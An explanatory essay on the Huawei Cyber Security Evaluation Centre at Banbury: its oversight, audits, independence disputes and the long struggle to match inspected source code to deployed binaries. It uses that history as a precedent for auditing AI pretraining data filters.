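# The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre as a Precedent for Confidential Code Review and for Auditing AI Training Data

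## What was the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, and what has it to do with AI training data?

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 so that security-vetted staff could check the confidential source code of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, for weaknesses. Huawei owned and funded the centre, which was in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and British intelligence directed the technical work. The staff reported their findings to the British government, Huawei's engineers, and the phone and broadband companies that had Huawei equipment in their networks.

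Reading the code was of limited use unless the equipment ran that same code, and for years nobody at the centre could show that it did. The centre's Oversight Board, set up in 2014 and chaired by the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports on the work each year. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the board wrote that it could not be confident that the two matched. By the next report, the centre had verified the match for eight product builds, though as a special project and not as a routine result of Huawei's processes (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). The figure for 2020 was again eight (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2021).

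Anyone who wants to check how companies train artificial intelligence now faces a similar difficulty. Some developers filter text about weapons out of the data their models learn from. Government inspectors could examine and approve the filter and still not know whether the developer had used it. In both cases, inspectors need to know whether what they examined is what went into use.

### Why Britain wanted inspection

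In 2003 BT, which runs much of Britain's telecommunications infrastructure, was seeking suppliers for a £10 billion upgrade of its network, and it told officials that Huawei was interested. *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a parliamentary inquiry by the Intelligence and Security Committee, reports that officials considered blocking the contract but judged the trade and diplomatic consequences too serious. The government might also have owed BT hundreds of millions of pounds in compensation. Officials first told the committee that they had lacked the legal power to block the contract, but later acknowledged that a 1984 act had given it to them. BT awarded the contract in 2005. Ministers first heard about the security concerns in January 2006, and Huawei equipment began to go into the network a year later. The HCSEC Oversight Board counts 2018 as the fifteenth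 year in which the government actively managed Huawei's presence, which puts the first year at 2004.

Most of the concern was about the Chinese state. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had been an army officer, and British agencies suspected China of being a leading source of state-sponsored cyber attacks. Huawei denied any direct link with the Chinese government or military and said that its employees owned 98.6% of the company. The Security Service (MI5) told the Intelligence and Security Committee in 2008 that China could in theory exploit weaknesses in Huawei equipment to get into BT's network. The Joint Intelligence Committee, a government body that assesses intelligence, had warned that such an attack would be very hard to detect or prevent and could let China intercept or disrupt traffic. Huawei would not need to have planted a weakness for this to happen, because attackers can also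 exploit accidental flaws. The NCSC has said that it does not believe Chinese state interference caused the defects that the centre later found.

Australia dealt with the same worry by keeping Huawei out of its national broadband network. Britain already had the equipment in place, and the parliamentary committee thought a ban on Chinese suppliers impractical because telecommunications companies everywhere bought equipment made or developed in China. The remaining option was to manage the risk. In February 2010 the government put its concerns to Huawei's British subsidiary and proposed a security centre, which opened nine months later. Huawei had a commercial reason to agree, because if it could satisfy Britain, it could point to that when dealing with more hostile governments.

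The software in telecommunications equipment runs to more than a million lines, and GCHQ, the intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs, told the committee that "it is just impossible to go through that much code" and be sure of finding every flaw. The centre's main job was to assess updates, where GCHQ's security experts thought malicious code was most likely to turn up. Other protections, such as the design of the networks, backed up this work. The centre started slowly because Huawei's headquarters worried about confidentiality if all of its code left China. The centre did not begin to receive the code for both the products and their underlying platforms until March 2012.

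### Source code, binaries, builds and hashes

Source code is the text that engineers write and that other people can read. Here is a complete program of two lines in the programming language C:

```
#include <stdio.h>
int main(void) { puts("hello"); }
```

The first line brings in a standard set of tools for input and output, and the second displays the word "hello". A processor cannot run this text directly, so a program called a compiler has to translate it into a binary, a file of machine instructions and data. On an ordinary Linux computer, that file begins with the bytes 7f 45 4c 46 and continues for thousands more. It contains very little readable text, apart from scraps such as 68 65 6c 6c 6f, the five letters of "hello". The build is the whole process of turning source code into a binary, including the tools and settings used. Engineers also call a single output of that process a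 build, as in "eight product builds".

Inspectors prefer to read source code because faults are much easier to see there than in the binary, but the network runs the binary. Suppose an inspector approves the two lines above, and the supplier then adds a third before compiling. The inspector has judged the source code correctly but doesn't know what the equipment is running. This can also happen without dishonesty, for example if an engineer compiles last month's version by mistake.

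One tool for catching such differences is the cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash, produces 64 characters. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and the remaining characters are just as different. Likewise, if an engineer changes one character of the greeting and recompiles the program, the hash of the binary changes completely. Two people in different countries can therefore check whether they hold the same file by comparing 64 characters, without sending the file.

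A hash cannot show that a binary came from a particular source file, because the two are different files and their hashes have no visible relation. Someone has to rebuild the source code that the inspectors read and compare the result with the binary in the equipment. For a two-line program on one computer, this takes seconds. It quickly gets harder, because another version of the compiler may turn the same source code into different bytes, and a build tool that writes the time of day into the file will produce a new hash on every attempt. At Huawei's scale, with what the Board called an extremely complex build process, it took most of a decade to do this for eight builds.

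A successful match between source and binary shows only that the inspectors were looking at the right code. As the HCSEC Oversight Board pointed out, it does not guarantee that the code is well engineered or secure.

### Training corpora, filters and training runs

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns from a training corpus, a very large collection of text and other data, much of it from the internet. The training run processes this corpus to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The contents of the corpus affect what the model can do. For example, a model trained on virology papers might be better at assisting with harmful work in biology, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

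A data filter is a set of rules and classifiers that removes chosen material from the corpus before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes one in detail. The team first had a language model list telltale terms from 24,453 biology papers and similar documents. The filter then searched every document in the corpus for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to need further checks and stayed in. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, which estimated the probability that a document held unwanted material. The filter removed documents whose probability was above a set threshold. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

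The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some from the full corpus and some from filtered versions. The models trained on filtered data did poorly on questions about the removed subject but showed no loss on unrelated ones. When the researchers trained them further, a step known as fine-tuning, on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, they resisted relearning the removed knowledge more than ten times as well as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

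The project used several versions of the filter. In the strongest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list caught, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a weaker version, they let the classifier return some documents to the corpus in the final phase. Reading the word list and the classifier would not be enough to tell which version was used for a given model.

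Thresholds matter in the same way. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at the AI company Anthropic in which a classifier scored each document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering at the threshold the researchers chose reduced a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the part of the score above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Other thresholds gave different trade-offs between safety and usefulness.

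### Why a government might inspect a filter

The threat that these filters address has become too real for governments to ignore. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported Anthropic's announcement that it had blocked scientists from using its models in ways that could support weapons development. According to Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, the research organisation RAND regards AI-enabled biological weapons as a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk, and its lead author on the subject said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. Filtering is a standard proposal for preventing AI from crossing them. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists it as one of five current practices, and Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues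 (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, made shared filters against weapons-relevant content a research priority.

Checking is most clearly justified for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing. A government that accepts this justification is relying on a claim about filtering it did not observe. Developers also have some reason to filter lightly, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality among the difficulties.

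Even a developer acting in good faith can choose a filter that doesn't work. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the most accurate classifier was a large model with written instructions about what to flag. But when they added it as a second step in filtering a real corpus, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than it would have with no filter. An inspector who had seen only the test scores would have picked the wrong filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents in their tests differed too much from real training data.

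The value of a verified filter is less certain. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work on protein sequences instead of text. The models got worse at virus-related tasks, as intended, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing time, even for the largest model. This is a much weaker result for filtering than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The later study does not overturn the earlier one, because they dealt with different kinds of model, but it is a reason not to treat proof of filtering as proof of safety, and the Board's warning about matching binaries applies here almost unchanged.

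Such an inspection should also be confidential, as the one at Banbury was. Researchers have to apply for access to the biology documents from which O'Brien and colleagues drew their word list, and a public catalogue of everything a filter had removed could help the people the filter was meant to hinder find that material. So the inspectors would probably work in private, examining the word list, the classifier and the threshold, and perhaps trying the filter on samples. They could learn what the filter removes, but they would still need evidence that the developer ran that version over the whole corpus and used only the filtered text in the training run.

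## Who ran the inspections, and how independent were they?

Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff. GCHQ, and later the NCSC, led the choice of managers, sponsored the staff's security clearances and approved the yearly list of products to examine. GCHQ needed Huawei to provide the code. Without GCHQ's involvement, British customers would have had no reason to trust an inspection by Huawei's own employees.

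### Owners, managers and staff

For ten years the centre was a business unit of Huawei's British subsidiary. In May 2019 the United States put the subsidiary, and the centre with it, on its Entity List, which restricts American sales to listed organisations. The sanctions tightened in 2020 and slowed the centre's work. On 1 November 2020, with the NCSC's agreement, Huawei transferred the centre to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list and had no other business. The HCSEC Oversight Board explained in its 2021 report that this was the only way to keep the centre going. Huawei remained the indirect owner, and the rules meant to protect the centre from Huawei's influence stayed the same.

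Huawei agreed a budget with the centre each year. The 2018 budget was 160% of the 2017 budget, partly because of a move to new premises. The centre's managing director controlled the spending under a Letter of Authority, in which Huawei delegated its power over the centre's finances, hiring and purchasing.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016) describes how GCHQ and Huawei chose the centre's three most senior managers. GCHQ led the process and chaired the selection panel, but Huawei also sat on the panel and the decision had to be unanimous, so either side could block a candidate.

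The same report describes the search for a successor to Andrew Hopkins, a former senior manager at GCHQ who was retiring as managing director. Huawei drafted the job description, GCHQ agreed it, and together they picked three people to interview. Two senior GCHQ officials sat on the panel with Huawei's global cyber security officer, a former senior British civil servant. The panel chose David Pollington, who had spent twelve years at Microsoft. He travelled to Shenzhen, where Huawei is based, for the company to ratify his appointment, and started work in March 2015. GCHQ then had to negotiate with Huawei so that he would gain independent control of the centre's money on time, because Huawei's usual probation period did not fit the handover timetable.

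All staff had to obtain Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain requires for work in its intelligence services. They could apply only after starting work, so new recruits spent their probation, typically six months, under escort. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), and another failed in 2018. All four had to leave, and nobody failed in the next two years.

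Vetting made it hard to enlarge the team. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications, held 115 telephone and 29 face-to-face interviews, and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, but one withdrew just before starting, leaving about one recruit for every 45 applications. Recruitment agencies had put forward 67 candidates who did not meet the basic conditions for clearance.

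The centre had 22 staff in January 2013 and 30 by the time of the 2016 report. It had 38 at the end of 2018, counting people who had accepted offers. Six resignations during 2019 brought the number down to 34 at one point, but it rose to 39 by the end of that year and was still 39 at the end of 2020.

### Parliament's objection

Before 2014 the centre worked under a written agreement between Huawei and the government, and some informal understandings. The Intelligence and Security Committee had assumed that Huawei paid for the centre and GCHQ ran it. It then learned that Huawei employed the staff and controlled the centre, and objected in its 2013 report that Huawei was "effectively policing themselves".

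GCHQ defended the arrangement in written evidence. It trusted the director, who had come from GCHQ and was, it said, the only non-Chinese employee at Huawei with full power over budgets and hiring. It also thought employees could change Huawei from within in a way outsiders could not, and cited the experience of independent testing companies such as EWA Canada, which had too little influence on the larger corporation. Employees could also use Huawei's internal database of defects, which the company almost never opened to third parties.

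The committee was not persuaded. It replied that pressure from within might make Huawei's engineers more careful, but would give Britain no further protection against deliberately planted flaws. GCHQ had also compared Huawei's employees with outside contractors, but the committee had asked why GCHQ's own staff could not do the work. The committee added that if Huawei occasionally gave third parties access to the database, it could give GCHQ access too. It recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff. If that proved impossible, it said, GCHQ should at least have a formal duty to audit the work, and the government should help to select the staff.

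The UK's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (July 2013) promised a review. The committee had also complained that the centre took so long to start. The response said that BT had managed its own risks with GCHQ's help since the beginning, and that a separate centre became necessary only when Huawei won contracts with other British companies.

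Kim Darroch, then the National Security Adviser, carried out the review, which involved visits to the centre, interviews and a study of the documents. The summary, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), accepts that the staff's position appeared to create conflicts of interest but concludes that they should stay with Huawei. The main reason was that Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access to the code if the reviewers worked for anyone else. Darroch also saw a risk that taxpayers would become liable for commercial losses if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers.

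These are practical reasons for tolerating a conflict of interest, but they don't remove it, so Darroch recommended closer supervision. Until then, GCHQ could influence appointments only by refusing someone clearance. He proposed that GCHQ lead the senior appointments, that Huawei formally commit to delivering code and equipment on time, and that auditors check the centre's independence every year. A new board would oversee all of this. The committee had lost the argument about who should employ the staff, but it got most of what it had asked for as a minimum.

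### The Oversight Board and the choice of products

Besides a chair from GCHQ and a deputy chair from Huawei, the board had members from government departments and the telecommunications industry. In 2021, Huawei had three seats and the centre's managing director had another. BT and Vodafone each had a representative, who served as an individual expert and had to leave the discussion if a commercial conflict arose. The board met about four times a year, reported to the National Security Adviser, and was not involved in the centre's daily work.

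Under its terms of reference, the board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the right to make the final decision if members disagreed. Huawei therefore could not outvote or obstruct GCHQ on ordinary business. By 2021, however, amending the terms required every member's written agreement, which gave Huawei a veto over changes to the board's powers.

The board dealt only with equipment that was in use in Britain, or under contract for use there, and that mattered to national security. The NCSC alone decided which products qualified. The operators (the phone and broadband companies), the NCSC and the centre agreed the priorities for the detailed programme, partly so that no single operator could dominate the work, and one of the NCSC's technical directors then signed the programme off.

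From 2015 they ranked types of equipment by risk, based on how widely operators used each type, how sensitive the information passing through it was, and how easily an attacker could reach it. The calculation was not specific to Huawei, so officials could have applied it to any supplier. The radio access network, which connects mobile phones to the rest of the system, was rated a significant risk and received a matching share of the effort.

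Operators could choose whether to use the centre, at least in the early years. In 2013, only three of the five British operators with Huawei equipment used it. GCHQ called the contractual side of its strategy, which relied on this kind of cooperation, "the most fragile part". In 2018, the centre's evaluations covered five operators.

### Keeping secrets and passing on flaws

Huawei and the British government both had to approve the centre's building, because Huawei was letting foreign intelligence officials direct an examination of its most valuable property and the government was letting a Chinese company's subsidiary house work that affected national security. When the centre moved in 2018, British security teams assessed whether the new site was secure enough, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code, as the HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019.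 The most sensitive work could not leave the building, so during the lockdowns of 2020 staff at home could develop tools and do research but couldn't carry out the centre's core work.

The operators also had secrets, because a list of the products that one company wanted the centre to examine would show its competitors what services it was about to launch. The board, which included BT and Vodafone, therefore did not normally see the full programme. Members also had to keep what they learned through the board confidential unless the owner of the information agreed to its release.

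Even so, the board was fairly open about its conclusions. In each of its seven annual reports, from 2015 to 2021, it decided it did not need a confidential annex, so the public versions contained its full analysis. It withheld some of the underlying documents. The 2016 report leaves out the Letter of Authority and the agreement on delivery times for commercial reasons. The auditors' own reports were also confidential, so the public could read only the board's summaries of them.

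When the centre's analysts found a flaw in the equipment, they raised it with the operator concerned, GCHQ and Huawei's product security team in Shenzhen without waiting for the annual report. If the flaw affected other British operators, the Shenzhen team was responsible for warning them, after agreeing the wording of any notice with the centre. Three of the flaws from 2015 needed specific action in working networks, which the government and the operators handled between them.

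### What the auditors tested

The board hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check every year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. GCHQ had approached three firms before the first audit in 2014. The board's chair, from GCHQ, and its deputy chair, from Huawei, both had to approve the choice of firm. The British government paid for the audits, and the auditors held Developed Vetting security clearance. They worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits.

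The auditors looked for ways Huawei could put pressure on the centre. They examined its budgeting, staff management, purchasing, evaluation planning and reporting of results, as well as the help it received from the rest of Huawei. They usually began with a review of the controls, followed by a rehearsal and then a full audit. They treated the budget agreed by Huawei and the centre as a given.

The board also agreed to exclude several questions from Ernst & Young's audit: whether the overall model was sensible, whether the staff were competent, whether they tested products well, and who could enter the building or get into the computer systems. An audit with no major concerns therefore meant that the centre had followed its rules on independence, but did not show whether those rules were adequate.

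GCHQ, and later the NCSC, assessed the staff's technical ability instead, and repeatedly praised it as world-class. This was not an independent opinion, since the same organisation directed the centre's work and chaired its board. Derek Jones, who writes the blog *The Shape of Code*, responded to the 2019 report by asking what the researchers were world-class at. He had heard that good software engineers were hard to attract because industry offered them better pay and more interesting work. That is hearsay, although the board also acknowledged that demand for these skills exceeded supply. The flaws the centre went on to find are better evidence of its ability than either opinion.

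According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's first report, the 2015 *HCSEC Report*, the auditors had no major concerns about the centre's independence, and later audits largely agreed. The audits did find smaller problems. The first showed that Huawei's corporate management could set staff bonuses without approval from the centre's managers, which is hard to reconcile with GCHQ's assurance to Parliament in 2013 that no Chinese national had a say in the staff's pay or bonuses. By the next audit, the centre's managers were setting the bonuses and Huawei was confirming them unchanged.

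The chief executive of Huawei UK had discretion over the managing director's bonus, which made up a significant part of the managing director's total pay. Ernst & Young pointed out that Huawei could use the bonus to encourage certain behaviour, regardless of how the centre performed. The board and GCHQ's information security arm considered the risk and accepted it as reasonable. They may have been right that a vetted professional would not be swayed by a bonus, but they left in place the kind of influence that the audit existed to find.

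British officials were responsible for some of the failures. In 2015 GCHQ let an encryption key expire and could not receive the centre's evaluation reports electronically for about four and a half months. The operators still received their reports, and the centre raised the most important problems with GCHQ directly. The auditors noted that GCHQ had temporarily lost one means of spotting undue influence. In the audits for 2016 and 2017, they found no record that officials had approved the evaluation plan.

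One finding kept coming back. Huawei often delivered code and equipment late, as these results show:

| Report | Time limits | Late deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 15 working days for software, 21 weeks for hardware | 1 of 4 software requests and 1 of 21 hardware requests tested |
| 2018 | 12 weeks for hardware | 4 hardware requests |
| 2019 | 30 days for source code, 12 weeks for hardware | Some requests; number not given |
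| 2021 | Not restated | 6 of 9 hardware requests |

The centre had allowed for delays in its plans, and its managers called the limits "aspirational". The two late deliveries in the 2016 report resulted from a customs delay and a fault in the transfer system, and the board accepted that Huawei was not to blame. It was also satisfied that the late hardware in 2020 had done no harm. Still, a supplier could send things late to hinder an inspection without openly refusing it. In the 2016 report, the auditors recommended that the centre set a firm date for each request and escalate any breach. They made a similar recommendation in 2019, and two years later the board listed the problem as unresolved.

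The audit of 2020 also found that the managing director's Letter of Authority had expired on 20 December 2020 and that Huawei had not issued another. Huawei later corrected this, and the board concluded that the lapse had not affected the centre's independence. But the managing director's control over money and staff, which GCHQ had emphasised to Parliament, depended on a letter that Huawei had to keep renewing.

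### Could Huawei influence the results?

The strongest evidence that Huawei did not control the centre's judgement is that the reports became increasingly critical of the company. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been sufficiently mitigated. A year later it offered only limited assurance, partly because nobody could trace the inspected code to the software in use. In 2019 it criticised Huawei's engineering more severely. Huawei paid for the centre's work and its executives sat on the board throughout, yet the members approved these reports unanimously.

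Huawei had more influence over what the centre received. Before late 2017, its headquarters had been sending only a subset of the source code from its controlled archives. When Huawei delivered the code again at the HCSEC Oversight Board's insistence, the centre's staff noticed that every new package contained more than the one it replaced. The board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything, but independent and well-qualified inspectors had been reading incomplete code for several years. Having GCHQ employ the inspectors would not have solved this, because they would have depended on the same deliveries.

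The HCSEC Oversight Board made its most direct complaint about independence in its 2021 report, one of its last. Parliament was then considering the Telecommunications (Security) Bill, which would give the government new powers over suppliers such as Huawei. The board wrote that uncertainty about the bill had led to "a contractual matter" that in practice limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine. It did not identify the contract or the products. It insisted that the NCSC must be free to choose products without legal or practical constraints, and repeated this in its conclusions. It added that Huawei understood its position.

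The episode fits poorly with the board's conclusion, in the same report, that the arrangements for independence had worked robustly during 2020. None of the auditors' four observations for that year concerned the contractual matter, and nothing in the board's summary suggests that they examined it. Formally, the NCSC had sole discretion and GCHQ had the final say on the board, but neither could easily force Huawei to keep cooperating once the company was unsure what it would get in return. Huawei did confirm that the centre would continue on the existing model for 2021.

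On this evidence, the committee was too pessimistic about whether Huawei's employees would report honestly. It was right that ownership mattered, but ownership harmed the supply of code, equipment and contracts more than the findings. The committee's point about deliberately planted flaws also stands. Darroch noted in 2013 that every vulnerability identified so far could be explained as a genuine mistake. That was reassuring about those flaws, but a skilled attacker could have hidden others well enough to escape the centre.

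### Could GCHQ exploit what it learned?

Huawei's customers outside the UK had a different reason to worry, because GCHQ gathers intelligence abroad as well as protecting networks at home. A team that searched Huawei's source code for weaknesses and reported them to GCHQ could, in principle, have helped the agency break into foreign networks. In 2013, Huawei's equipment was in use in 140 countries.

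GCHQ could not easily keep a weakness for its own use, mainly because Huawei also received the findings. The centre and Huawei's security team shared a system for tracking flaws, so the company knew what to fix, and British operators had the same equipment and wanted it repaired. One argument against the committee's proposal that GCHQ employ the inspectors itself is that Huawei would then have had less assurance that it was hearing about everything they found.

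This protection had limits. A flaw can be exploited until the manufacturer writes a fix and operators install it, and operators in other countries may take longer than British ones. The HCSEC Oversight Board observed in 2016 that some weaknesses in older designs were very difficult to fix in running networks. GCHQ also directed the centre's basic research into tools and techniques, including ways of searching for the same weakness across many products, and the terms of reference put that research outside the board's scope.

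Much would also depend on Huawei hearing about flaws promptly. There could be a good reason to delay reporting a very serious one, such as letting British operators protect themselves first, but during the delay GCHQ would know of a weakness that Huawei did not. No public evidence shows that GCHQ exploited a flaw found at Banbury, though such evidence would be unlikely to become public. Ernst & Young could not settle the question, because it had been asked to check the centre's independence from Huawei, not from GCHQ.

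## Why could the inspected code not be matched to the software in use, and was this ever fixed?

The centre could not match the code it inspected to the software in British networks because Huawei's headquarters had sent it incomplete code and Huawei's engineers could not reliably build the same binary twice. Huawei supplied the missing code in 2017. It then improved the build process for some products, and by the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds. Huawei promised to do the same for every network product it sold in Britain from December 2020, but the board's 2021 report stops at the end of that month, too early to show whether Huawei did.

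### The standard Huawei had to meet

In 2010, the year the centre opened, the part of GCHQ that later became the NCSC demanded the remedy, proper configuration management, from Huawei. This means keeping a controlled record of exactly which versions of the code, tools and settings went into each build, so that an engineer can find out what any binary contains and build it again. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2020 report explained that the NCSC wanted to trace each binary back to the code and to the people who wrote it.

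Britain's strategy had always depended on ensuring that Huawei compiled the same code the centre examined, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report. In a well-run build process, the normal records would be enough to confirm this. Huawei's process was too complex for that, so officials adopted binary equivalence as an interim step. The binary the centre built in Banbury had to be equivalent to the one Huawei's developers in China had released to customers. The two did not have to be identical, but the NCSC expected any differences to be easy to explain.

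An invented example shows what this involves. Suppose the centre builds a product and gets a file of exactly the same length as the released one, but 40 bytes differ:

| What differs | Released file | Centre's file | Places | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the build | 80 42 97 5a | 40 35 11 5b | 3 | 12 |
| Name of the build folder | shenzhen | banbury1 | 3 | 24 |
| Destination of a jump in the program | 2c 1a 00 00 | d0 e5 ff ff | 1 | 4 |

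The times are midnight on 1 March 2018, when Huawei built the product, and noon on 1 June, when the centre built it. Together with the folder names, they account for 36 differing bytes. The inspectors should check even these, because a program can behave differently after a certain date or load files from a particular folder. They can test their explanation by fixing their machine's clock at midnight on 1 March, renaming their folder to "shenzhen" and building the product again. If they are right, all 36 differences will disappear.

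The other four bytes determine which part of the program the processor runs next. They point 6,700 bytes forward in the released file, to a routine that accepts any password, and 6,704 bytes back in the centre's file, to a routine that checks the password. Although 90% of the differences have been explained, the released product would let anyone in. The inspectors cannot treat the two files as equivalent until someone explains why those four bytes differ.

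Someone at Huawei may have altered the released file, or the build in China may have used a setting, left over from testing, that selects the routine without the password check. If the inspectors find that setting and use it to reproduce the released file, they have shown that the source code and the setting together produce the binary in the equipment. The product would still accept any password despite the match, which illustrates the HCSEC Oversight Board's warning that a match is no assurance of quality or security.

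### The missing code

The centre first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board later explained that a delivery team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting code from the company's controlled archives only for the features that British operators had bought. The team may have done this because the company worried about its code leaving China. A compiler needs all the code that went into a released binary to reproduce it. If a product contains ten features and the inspectors have the code for six, their build will differ from the released one, and they cannot know whether the other four features are safe.

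The centre also had a great deal of code that it did not need, while some of what it needed was still in China. In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board described tools that the staff had developed to pick out the code that contributed to the final build from a "massive oversubscription" of code that did not.

For several years the public heard little about this. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) mentions binary equivalence only briefly, in a technical section listing what the centre's new tools could help to establish. A year later the Oversight Board called it a key capability for the long term and a very challenging one, given Huawei's complex build process, but said that the centre's initial work "shows promise". Neither passage mentions that the centre had tried and failed in 2011.

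It is also unclear when officials understood why the match had failed. If they knew in 2011, they let the centre work on incomplete code for more than five years. If they found out later, the failed match had not led anyone to establish what was missing.

In 2016, at the NCSC's request, the centre wrote a report on defects in Huawei's build process, and Huawei rejected the findings. In December of that year, however, Huawei promised to provide its full source code and its build environments (the machines, tools and settings used to build the software), and to deliver binary equivalence for all products. The HCSEC Oversight Board did not give a month for the rejection, so Huawei may have changed its mind or may still have disputed the findings when it made the promise. The centre found the same defects again in 2018, and the board concluded that they existed throughout Huawei's product lines.

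Huawei did better at supplying the source code. It agreed to redeliver by December 2017 all the code for products it had previously sent to the centre, and the HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2018 that Huawei had finished three months early. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the shortfall had not been confined to a few products.

The bigger packages did not prove that Huawei had sent everything. In 2020 the HCSEC Oversight Board wrote only that Huawei "appears" to have provided the full code for British products since 2017. The best way to check is to build the code, because the build will probably fail or produce a different binary if an important part is missing. Until the centre could do that, it had to take Huawei's word that the deliveries were complete.

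### How the board disclosed the problem

The HCSEC Oversight Board published its third annual report for the National Security Adviser in July 2017. The board said a year later that this report had raised two significant issues: headquarters had been extracting only a subset of the code, and Huawei's developers could not get a consistent binary when they built a product repeatedly. Yet the board reached the same overall conclusion as in 2015 and 2016, that the centre had "fulfilled its obligations in respect of the provision of assurance" that any risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated.

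The board could defend that sentence because it is mainly about whether the centre had done its job. The centre had, and its work had helped to expose the problem. But most readers would take the sentence to mean that the risks were under control. For example, The Independent's *Huawei poses security risk to UK telecoms network, British spies warn* reported in 2018 that the three previous reports had all concluded that the risks "had been mitigated".

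In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board separated the two points. It said that the centre had done the technical work required of it, but that the board could give only limited assurance about the risks. One of its reasons, the missing link between the inspected code and the software in use, had also applied in 2017. The board's wording suggests that the text of the earlier report may already have described the assurance as limited, in which case that report's headline conclusion was misleading. Perhaps the board expected the redelivery of code, then under way, to solve the problem quickly. By February 2018 the board's chairman was concerned enough to write to the National Security Adviser about the problem.

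*Huawei*, a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, argued that the mismatch might make much of the centre's testing irrelevant to the security of the products in use. It also said that the three latest reports had all noted the problem, but the board was less frank in 2016 than this suggests.

The criticism applies to source code reviews that found nothing wrong, because Britain learned little from them about a product that might contain other code. But the centre also tested working equipment, and for its most detailed evaluations it imitated an operator's network, using real configurations where it could, as the HCSEC Oversight Board described in 2016. A flaw that the staff could demonstrate on a released product was real whether or not they had the right source code. The mismatch therefore weakened the centre's reassurances much more than its discoveries,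 and the reassurances mattered more to a government worried about code that a supplier might have hidden.

### The four-product pilot

Once the full code was in Banbury, the remaining obstacle was the build. The board had asked Huawei's developers to do more of the manual work of producing matching binaries, with the centre checking the results. The developers first studied why the centre's attempts to repeat a build kept failing, and found that Huawei's own build process was not repeatable. This was a more basic problem than the missing code. If Huawei could build the same product twice and get two different binaries, a difference between the centre's binary and the released one was no longer a sign that anything was wrong, and the inspectors had no clear way to recognise a difference that mattered.

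The NCSC and the centre then had Huawei analyse four products from different product groups. All four had the same underlying faults, which showed that the problem was not limited to one team. The centre worked with Huawei to correct them, which took considerable effort on all sides. In 2017 the centre left three new posts unfilled because the work was so unpredictable that its managers could not yet tell what skills they would need.

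By the time of the 2018 report, the pilot had succeeded for one product, a broadband head end, which is the equipment at the operator's end of customers' broadband lines. The centre could repeatedly build its software from source and get the version that Huawei distributed. The HCSEC Oversight Board expected operators to install this version during their normal updates. It expected the pilot's other three products and a second batch to be ready by mid-2018, and all remaining products by mid-2020.

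A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board had to report that very little of this had happened:

| Pilot product | Expected in 2018 | Position in the 2019 report |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband head end | Operators to install the matched version | No British operator able to install it |
| 4G radio equipment | Repeatable release by mid-2018 | Binary delivered, but the centre's checks unfinished |
| 4G core network | Repeatable release by mid-2018 | Binary delivered, with checks only beginning at the end of 2018 |
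| Optical transmission | Repeatable release by mid-2018 | Binary delivered, but checks postponed to 2019 |

No British operator was using the matched version of the head end, because it depended on particular versions of other items that British networks did not have. So after eight years the centre could link one released product to its source code, but could not link any of the products that operators were using.

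### What was wrong with the builds

As Huawei's developers took on more of the work, they produced more and more unexpected files. Officials asked the centre to find out why. Its staff worked backwards through what the HCSEC Oversight Board called an "exceptionally complex and poorly controlled" process and found faults in the machines, the tools and the source code.

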